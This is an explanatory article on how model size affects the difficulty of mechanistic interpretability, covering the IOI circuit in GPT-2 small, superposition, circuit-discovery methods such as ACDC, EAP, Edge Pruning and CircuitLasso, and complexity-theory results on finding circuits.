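# How model size affects the difficulty of interpreting neural networks

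## What is being interpreted, and five ways it can get harder

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce a behaviour. It is usually compared to reverse engineering a compiled program. Anyone who has the network's file can read every number in it, but nobody wrote those numbers by hand, and no comments explain them. The first language models to be explained in detail were small, and the models people now use are hundreds or thousands of times larger. A common claim is that the circuits inside a network grow in complexity faster than the network grows in size, which would make large models harder to interpret every year. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary and a definition of "complex" or "harder".

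### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes logits from text. "Model size" here means the number of parameters. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers often study, has about 124 million.

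The model starts with a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

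Each layer has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query, computed at the current token, with keys computed at the current and earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more weight the head gives that position, and the more it copies from there into the residual stream at the current token. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens where it puts most of its weight. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector there into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and adds the result back to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

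Because every part adds to a shared sum, researchers can draw the whole model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from each component to any later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on some task, and a sub-circuit is a part of a circuit that does one step of that task. Researchers choose what to count as a component, such as whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or the features described below. So the size of a circuit with 26 heads can't be directly compared with the size of one with 400 edges.

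### A worked example: indirect object identification

The most studied circuit in a language model performs a grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). For example, a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has to continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this measure because components add to it roughly linearly, and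 because anything that promotes names in general cancels out.

To learn which components produce the gap, researchers interfere with them. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution and see how the output changes. The crudest version sets the contribution to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never receive when the model runs normally, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They instead substituted the component's average contribution over sentences with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to"). This average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as that a name belongs in a certain slot, but erases the information about which name occurs twice.

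Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter saves the model's activations on one prompt, then runs the model on a second, slightly different prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how much the logit difference changes. The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) change one name in the IOI prompt to get "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which flips the right answer. Components that respond only to the presence of two names, or to a store, behave the same on both prompts, so patching them doesn't change the logit difference.

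The direction of the swap matters too. Pasting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while pasting a clean one into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that can each do the job alone. Corrupting either one changes nothing because the other still works, so an experimenter who only corrupted them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

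Working backwards from the output with a version of patching that alters only chosen connections, Wang and colleagues arrived at the following account of the Mary and John sentence:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". They write into the residual stream a signal that the name is a repeat, together with the position of its earlier occurrence.
2. Induction heads deliver much the same signal by another route. Previous-token heads have already copied "John" into the position of the next word, "went", and the induction heads at the second "John" attend to that position.
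3. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pick up the signal and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads. This steers the name movers away from both occurrences of "John".
4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy it to the output.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token A appeared earlier with B after it, then at the next A the head raises the logit of B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies the identity of A into the position of B, where the induction head can match it to the later A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which such heads promote "sat on the mat".

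In the IOI circuit, these heads do a different job. Their output indicates the position of the first "John", and predicting that "went" comes next would be useless there. Knowing what a head does in one setting is therefore not enough to know what it does in another.

The full circuit has 26 heads, more than the four steps seem to need. Two are negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, and eight are backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

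Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, with the rest of the network disabled, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and recovered 87% of the logit difference. This score depends partly on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved, including whether to cut nodes or edges and what value to put in their place. They found that small changes in these choices shift the score considerably. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26-head circuit at 96% when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, but at 64% when they used values from individual three-name prompts.

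### Features and superposition

Heads and MLP blocks are parts of the architecture, and they may not correspond to separate units of meaning. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store more than two features there if it lets their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and produced it in small artificial networks. For three equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, like three arrows A, B and C pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8. Each arrow is 120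 degrees from the others, so when only A is present, a readout along A gives 1 and the readouts along B and C give −½. A later layer that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers the exact values, which are 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

| Features present | Readouts along A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

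When two features are present, the readout finds both at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, no decoder can then distinguish all three features from none. The scheme is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a layer's width doesn't tightly limit how many features it can hold. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one. Because of it, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks meant to separate the overlapping features.

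### Five meanings of "harder"

When someone says a larger model is harder to interpret, at least five quantities could be going up: the number of candidate circuits, the effort needed to search them, the size of the circuit found, the number of equally good circuits, and the share of behaviour left unexplained.

Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is either in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2 to the power 144 possible sets of heads, about 2 × 10⁴³. Every additional head doubles that number. This growth alone does not make the search for a circuit difficult in practice, just as a navigation program can find a short route across a continent despite the huge number of possible routes.

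The compute needed for the search matters in practice, and it depends on the method. Patching components one at a time takes more runs on a bigger model. Tigges and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation that scores every edge at once, in a fixed number of runs whatever the model's size, though each run still takes more compute on a bigger model. The approximation loses some accuracy.

The size of a circuit depends only partly on the model. It also depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit has to recover and on the method used to find it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of the first as a trade-off curve, where recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues ran two automated ones on IOI in GPT-2 small and took the smallest circuit they had tested from each that reached 85%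 faithfulness. One circuit had about 260 edges and the other had 6,498. Some of that gap may come from how each method represents the model as a graph, but a 25-fold difference within a single model is a reason for caution when comparing circuit sizes between models.

More than one circuit may also explain the same behavior. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a shorter one that omitted the backup and negative heads. The shorter circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their own circuit's was off by 0.46. To distinguish the two, they removed the same heads from each circuit and from the full model, then checked whether performance changed by the same amount. The shorter circuit did visibly worse when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But there were too many possible removals to check them all, and both circuits failed badly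 on the most damaging sets their search found. If larger models have more equally faithful circuits for a behavior, finding one of them explains less.

Last, a circuit can be small, faithful on average and found with little compute, and still leave much unexplained. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in just under 1% of IOI prompts. The 26-head circuit agrees with the model on more than 99% of the prompts the model gets right, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reproduces only 15% of the mistakes. Restoring 63 omitted contributions, each from one head at one position, raised that to 75% on fresh prompts and barely affected agreement on the other prompts. The circuit also doesn't explain the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left them all running, and reported that the model cannot do the task with every MLP block after the first removed. The circuit covers only one sentence pattern out of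 everything GPT-2 small can do.

These quantities need not grow together, so whether a larger model is harder to interpret can depend on which one is measured. Tigges and colleagues looked for IOI circuits in Pythia, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits tended to get larger with the model, but the number of runs needed to find them stayed fixed and the algorithm they carried out remained much the same.

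People who make claims about scale often don't say which quantity they mean. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that mechanistic analyses "can scale poorly" because the relevant computations may be spread over many components and because complex behaviours unfold over long stretches of text. The first reason is about circuit size. The second is about how ambitious the task is, and would also apply to a small model that could do the task. Elsewhere they warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand of it may widen as models grow, which is a concern about the unexplained share. Olsson and colleagues (2022) were more specific. They had causal evidence that induction heads account for most of a small attention-only model's ability to learn from its context, but only correlational evidence for large models.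 In their case, greater size made it harder to show that a mechanism they had already found explained most of the behaviour.

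## How many sub-circuits are possible, and what it costs to search them

The simplest argument that large models must be harder to interpret is that they have more possible circuits. A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits, so GPT-2 small, with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, has 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP block. That makes 5,200 components and 2⁵²⁰⁰ possible circuits, a number with 1,566 digits.

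Even more circuits are possible when they are made of edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The same method gives about 40 million edges for Chinchilla.

### How the count grows with model size

Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices that read from the residual stream or write to it. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the length of the residual stream's vector (768 in GPT-2 small), so a model with L layers has about P = 12Ld². Suppose designers make models deeper and wider in the same proportion and keep the size of each head fixed. Then:

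1. L grows in proportion to d, so P grows as d³.
2. Heads per layer grow as d and so does the number of layers, so the total number of heads grows as d², which is P^(2/3).
3. An edge joins two components, so the number of possible edges grows as the square of the number of heads, which is P^(4/3).

Doubling both depth and width, for example, gives 8 times the parameters, 4 times the heads and 16 times the possible edges.

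Real models follow this rule only roughly. Chinchilla has about 565 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so it should have 68 times as many heads, but it has 36 times as many because each of its heads is twice as large. The rule is more accurate for models with heads of equal size. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Chinchilla has 5.4 times as many parameters and about 10 times as many edges, which gives a scaling exponent of about 1.4.

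The number of possible edges grows faster than the model, and the number of subsets of those edges grows exponentially. These counts cover every connection a circuit could use, so we can't tell from them how many a model actually uses for a given task. A 156-line computer program also has 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of lines, but a programmer may still read it in an afternoon.

Complexity theorists have proved that finding the smallest faithful circuit is intractable in the worst case, but practical methods only need to find one that is reasonably small and faithful. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, lists 13 such methods. They differ mainly in whether they test edges one by one, estimate all the edges' effects from gradients, train a mask over the edges, or fit a statistical model to recorded activations.

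### Testing edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates what researchers had been doing by hand:

1. The researcher chooses a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold. The program runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves the activations.
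2. Starting from the output, it picks one edge, replaces the signal on that edge with the corrupted value, and reruns the model on the original prompts.
3. It measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If removing the edge increased the divergence by less than the threshold, the edge is gone for good. Otherwise it stays.
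4. The program repeats this for the other edges, working back towards the input. The edges that remain are the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had described.

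Other results were less stable. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the metric on IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers, which work against the right answer. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs, the method researchers usually prefer.

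The order in which ACDC tests edges can also matter. If two edges can each do the same job alone, ACDC deletes the first one it tests and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two and doesn't show that the other exists.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so it needs up to one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) per edge for each batch of prompts. The number of passes therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes, which is still a lot of passes on a large model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but that is true of the number of subsets, not the number of passes.

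### Estimating every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues developed, replaces these tests with an estimate. It relies on the backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how much a small change in each activation would change the output. That rate of change is the gradient. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

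Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L (a number that rises as performance falls) with respect to v's input. If corruption moves a signal from 2 to 5, and the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

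The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the original value to the corrupted one, which is often false. For example, if a head puts 99.9% of its attention on "Mary", a slight change to its query makes almost no difference, so the gradient is near zero. But replacing the whole query could shift its attention elsewhere.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP still matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, since a rough score can be enough to separate a few important edges from thousands of irrelevant ones. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

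Hanna and colleagues argued that matching a known circuit is too weak a test, because a circuit can include most of the right parts and still fail to do the task. They tested GPT-2 small on sentence openings such as "The keys on the cabinet", which need a plural verb. EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. One cause was that EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, and little else works without that edge.

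Hanna and colleagues' own method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted input and the original one. An effect that is invisible at the original input usually shows up at one of the other points. Five points were enough in practice. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks tested, and much more faithful on some. EAP-IG was better at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which determine whether a small circuit works, though its estimates of the effects weren't consistently more accurate.

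Approximating patching with gradients can still produce less faithful circuits. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

### A worked example: 124 million and 13 billion parameters

The table compares the passes needed for one batch of prompts. For EAP-IG it assumes five forward and five backward passes, plus one or two more to record the original and corrupted activations.

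| | GPT-2 small | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 13 billion |
| Possible edges | 32,491 | 3,872,820 |
| Passes for ACDC | up to 32,491 | up to 3,872,820 |
| Passes for EAP | 3 | 3 |
| Passes for EAP-IG | about 12 | about 12 |

Each pass also takes about 105 times as much compute on CodeLlama, because compute per pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The total compute for EAP-IG's passes therefore rises about 105-fold. ACDC also needs 119 times as many passes, so the total for its passes rises about 12,500-fold. Under the growth rules above, the compute for passes grows as P for EAP-IG and as P^(7/3) for ACDC.

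Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC took 5.2 hours to run on 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, using one Nvidia H100 chip. Multiplying that time by 12,500 gives about seven years. The actual time would probably be shorter, because small models run inefficiently on such chips, but few researchers would attempt a search that long.

EAP and EAP-IG must multiply two vectors of length d for every edge, and the computation this takes grows faster than the model. In GPT-2 small, this step takes about 25 million multiplications per token, a fifth of a forward pass. In CodeLlama-13B, it takes about 20 billion, or one and a half forward passes. The step runs quickly on current chips, but it means that total computation is not quite proportional to model size, even though the number of passes is fixed.

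### Training a mask over the edges

Edge Pruning, introduced by Bhaskar and colleagues, finds a circuit by training. Each edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the original signal the receiving component gets. The corrupted signal makes up the rest, so 0.3 means 30% original and 70% corrupted. Training adjusts all these numbers together but doesn't change the model's own parameters. It keeps the output close to the full model's while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards 0. At the end, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

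Because the method adjusts the numbers together, it can account for edges that matter only in combination. On IOI with 30 sentence patterns, Edge Pruning needed less than half as many edges as ACDC for an equally faithful circuit. The next table compares the methods when each had to discard about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
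|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with the number of prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. The method uses each prompt many times when there are 200, and uses nearly all of them once when there are 100,000.

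Edge Pruning's drawback is that it uses more memory. In an ordinary transformer, the software doesn't have to record which component wrote what to the residual stream. Edge Pruning gives each component its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store each output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 chips to run it on CodeLlama-13B.

They tested whether that model solves a problem the same way when the prompt contains instructions as when it contains worked examples. The problems were logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", which the model had to label true or false. Edge Pruning found one circuit for each type of prompt, and Bhaskar and colleagues then tested both circuits, and the edges they share, on both types.

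| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges and come within three percentage points of the full model on their own type of prompt. They share 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both types of prompt.

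Accuracy slightly overstates how closely the circuits match the full model. The circuit found with instructions gives the same answer as the model on only 90% of prompts, so it is right on some prompts where the model is wrong, and vice versa. Bhaskar and colleagues did not work out what either circuit computes. They examined one small region, offered a conjecture about it, and wrote that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret in full. Their search reduced 3.9 million edges to about a thousand, which is still a lot for a person to work through.

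### Fitting a regression to recorded activations

All the methods so far change something inside the model or calculate what a change would do. CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses only activations saved while the model runs on many prompts, with no backward pass. It predicts each component's activation from a weighted sum of earlier components' activations, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero (a standard statistical technique called the lasso). CircuitLasso draws an edge between two components wherever the weight is not zero.

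Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers whose true circuits are known, 16 of them synthetic and one trained for indirect object identification (IOI). They counted the edges each method got wrong. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors in 16 seconds, EAP-IG 2.98 in 49 seconds, and EAP 3.61 in 34 seconds. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges.

CircuitLasso was motivated by circuits made of features. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small can have around 30,000 features per layer, which allows about 900 million edges between two adjacent layers. That is too many to test one by one, and a trainable mask would need a parameter for each. CircuitLasso also needs a weight for each edge, but fitting the weights is a simpler problem, with a single minimum error that the algorithm can approach steadily.

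In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the study, Yin and colleagues looked for features that made a profession classifier rely on gender. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a patching-based method, and its advantage grew slightly with model size. But this task only involved ranking features at a single layer. The only circuit they traced through several layers was in GPT-2 small.

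Methods that only observe a model can link two components that vary together even when neither affects the other. In the GPT-2 small circuit, Yin and colleagues found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They judged it spurious, probably a result of the two often appearing in the same sentences. They advise against reading the weights as exact causal effects. An edge from CircuitLasso is best treated as a candidate for a patching experiment.

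### How accurate the methods are on larger models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares search methods on the same tasks in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method produces circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them, so that one arbitrary circuit size doesn't decide the result. *MIB* plots the circuits' faithfulness against their size and scores the method by the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness. Zero is the best score, and random circuits score about 0.7.

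The first four columns below are for IOI. The last is for the ARC Challenge set, which consists of harder grade-school science questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
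| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

The table has gaps partly because patching every edge took too long on the two larger models. Uniform gradient sampling, a learned-mask method that resembles Edge Pruning, also left gaps because it ran out of memory. The gradient methods were the main ones that ran everywhere, and EAP-IG had the best average.

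Patching every edge did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the exact effects that EAP and EAP-IG estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few prompts because it was so slow. They also raise the more basic problem that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

EAP-IG's score on IOI does not decline from 124 million parameters to 8 billion. The task mattered more than model size. Within Llama-3.1, EAP-IG scored 0.00 on two-digit arithmetic, 0.11 on easy science questions and 0.22 on harder ones. The comparison between models favors large ones, though, because the benchmark measures circuit size as a percentage of edges. One percent is about 325 edges in GPT-2 small and, counted the same way, roughly 16,000 in Llama-3.1 8B.

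Researchers have since improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two of the most effective approaches in a competition based on *MIB* were to combine several methods' scores and to filter out components whose effects were unstable.

### Models that choose their own wiring

The models in these tests are all dense, which means they use every parameter to process every token. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts. In place of one MLP block, a layer has a pool of smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Gemma4-26B-A4B selects 8 of 128 experts in each such layer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects 8 of 256, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations per layer for a single token.

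Using a mixture of experts adds components, and it also makes the active part of the graph depend on the prompt, whereas a dense model has the same graph on every prompt. A circuit found on one set of prompts may run through experts that the model doesn't select on another.

Routing also complicates patching. When an experimenter replaces an expert's output, the residual stream changes, and routers in later layers may select different experts. The measured effect then includes both the replacement and any switches it caused. Gradients don't capture these switches. If two experts are almost tied for the last place in the router's selection, a tiny change in its scores can swap one for the other and make the output jump. The gradient describes only how the output changes while the selected experts stay the same.

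Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the damage in those two models by replacing selected experts at up to three layers and recording the change in the logit difference between the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the strongest wrong answer. They compared this change with the prediction of a refined gradient method, which also uses second derivatives and takes five steps between the original and replaced outputs.

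| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, later routers free to switch | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Average error, later selections frozen | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of effect kept when frozen | 91% | 93% |

Freezing the later selections removed almost all the error, so switching must have caused most of it. Taking 20 steps instead of 5 made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues also found that adding up the measured effects of replacing each expert alone did not fully predict what happened when they replaced several at once. On Qwen3.6, that sum identified 69% of the five most influential combinations out of 32.

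They also built a predictor that estimates which later experts will switch and adds their effect. It cut the error by 60–63% on Qwen3.6 and 22–47% on Gemma4, depending on the question set, but it currently takes more compute than running the edited model. A researcher who wants accurate results from a mixture-of-experts model can therefore either freeze the routing, and study a model that cannot switch experts as the real one does, or make the replacements one at a time and run a separate pass for each.

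## What complexity theory proves about finding circuits

Complexity theorists prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for other problems, where decades of attempts have found none, rather than by counting the possible answers. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

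*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies this approach to circuits in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that consist only of layers of neurons. It treats each neuron as a component. In the basic version of the problem, a circuit must give exactly the same yes-or-no output as the full network when every other neuron is removed. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

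### Why checking a circuit is easier than finding the smallest one

The central proof turns a puzzle about graphs into a neural network. A small version uses five people (Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve) and six friendships: Ann–Ben, Ben–Cara, Cara–Dan, Dan–Eve, Eve–Ann and Ann–Cara. The network has 13 neurons in four layers:

1. One input neuron, set to 1, sends its signal to five person neurons, which pass it on.
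2. Each of six friendship neurons adds the signals from its two people and subtracts 1. It is active only if both people are in the circuit.
3. The output neuron gives 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active, and 0 otherwise.

The full network outputs 1. A smaller circuit with the same output needs the input neuron, the output neuron, three friendship neurons and a neuron for each person those friendships connect. Ann, Ben and Cara are all friends with one another, so their three friendships involve only three people and give a circuit of 8 neurons, the fewest possible. The friendships Ben–Cara, Cara–Dan and Dan–Eve also produce the same output, but they involve four people, so that circuit has 9 neurons.

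A researcher can check a proposed circuit by counting its neurons and running it once. Finding the smallest circuit means finding three mutual friends, which is easy among five people because they form only ten groups of three. But suppose there are 1,000 people and the output neuron requires 190 active friendships, which is how many 20 mutual friends have among them. There are then about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20 to consider, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

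A problem is in NP if its solutions are quick to check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit of limited size that works on one given input is NP-complete. They showed how to quickly rewrite a known NP-complete problem, finding a group of mutual friends of a given size, as a circuit problem. A method that always found small circuits quickly would therefore solve the friends problem quickly too.

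### Shallow networks, small circuits and approximate answers

If the difficulty came only from depth, or from looking for large circuits, the problem would be what theorists call fixed-parameter tractable. This means that the explosive growth in running time depends only on some quantity that stays small in practice. For example, when that quantity, k, is 20, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a billion steps for a network of n = 1,000 neurons, which is manageable. A method that takes nᵏ steps would need 10⁶⁰.

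The friendship network has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights no larger than 1, however many people it includes. Adolfi and colleagues used these properties to show that circuit finding is not fixed-parameter tractable in depth, in the number of inputs or outputs, in the largest weight or bias, or in the size of the circuit sought, even if all of these are small at once. The result relies on an assumption somewhat stronger than the usual one that P (the class of problems with fast methods) differs from NP. The finding about circuit size matters most for interpretability because it means that a behaviour may depend on a very small circuit that is still hard to find.

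Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty either. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and fast methods that can come within any chosen percentage of its size. Under further standard assumptions, they also ruled out several probabilistic methods, including ones that fail in only a small number of cases. These results don't by themselves rule out a fast method that guarantees a circuit no more than, for example, twice the minimum size.

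Counting circuits is also hard. Problems of counting solutions belong to a class called #P, and the hardest of them are at least as difficult as anything in NP, because a count above zero shows that a solution exists. Researchers could use a count of small circuits to work out how likely a search is to find one by chance, and whether a circuit they have found is one of many. The table lists the results for five tasks, where "hard" after the name of a class means at least as difficult as everything in that class.

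| Task | On one input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| Count such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons to patch so that the output matches another input's | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit (explained below) | polynomial time | open |

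### Circuits that pass every test and fail elsewhere

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which must match the network on a known set of inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on every possible input. For a global circuit, even checking a candidate can be hard. A network with 100 yes-or-no input variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. A single input on which the candidate and the network disagree proves the candidate wrong, but no known fast method can always prove that no such input exists.

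The global problem is to decide whether a single circuit works for every input. Questions of the form "is there an X that works for every Y?" make up a class called Sigma-2, one level above NP, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small global circuit is among the hardest problems in it. Researchers can translate the local problem into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete too, but engineers have built solvers that work well on many practical cases. The global problem has no fast translation into SAT unless NP and Sigma-2 turn out to be the same class.

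If a network should sound an alarm when either of two sensors is on, but the second sensor is off in every test example, a circuit that ignores the second sensor will pass every test. It will fail the first time only that sensor comes on. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between local and global problems partly explains such "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on one dataset but not on others.

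Any finite test can miss a failure, so complexity theory isn't needed to explain the illusions. The theorem implies that no fast, general method is likely to rule them out. Tests of a language model can cover only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance on 100,000 sentences of one type.

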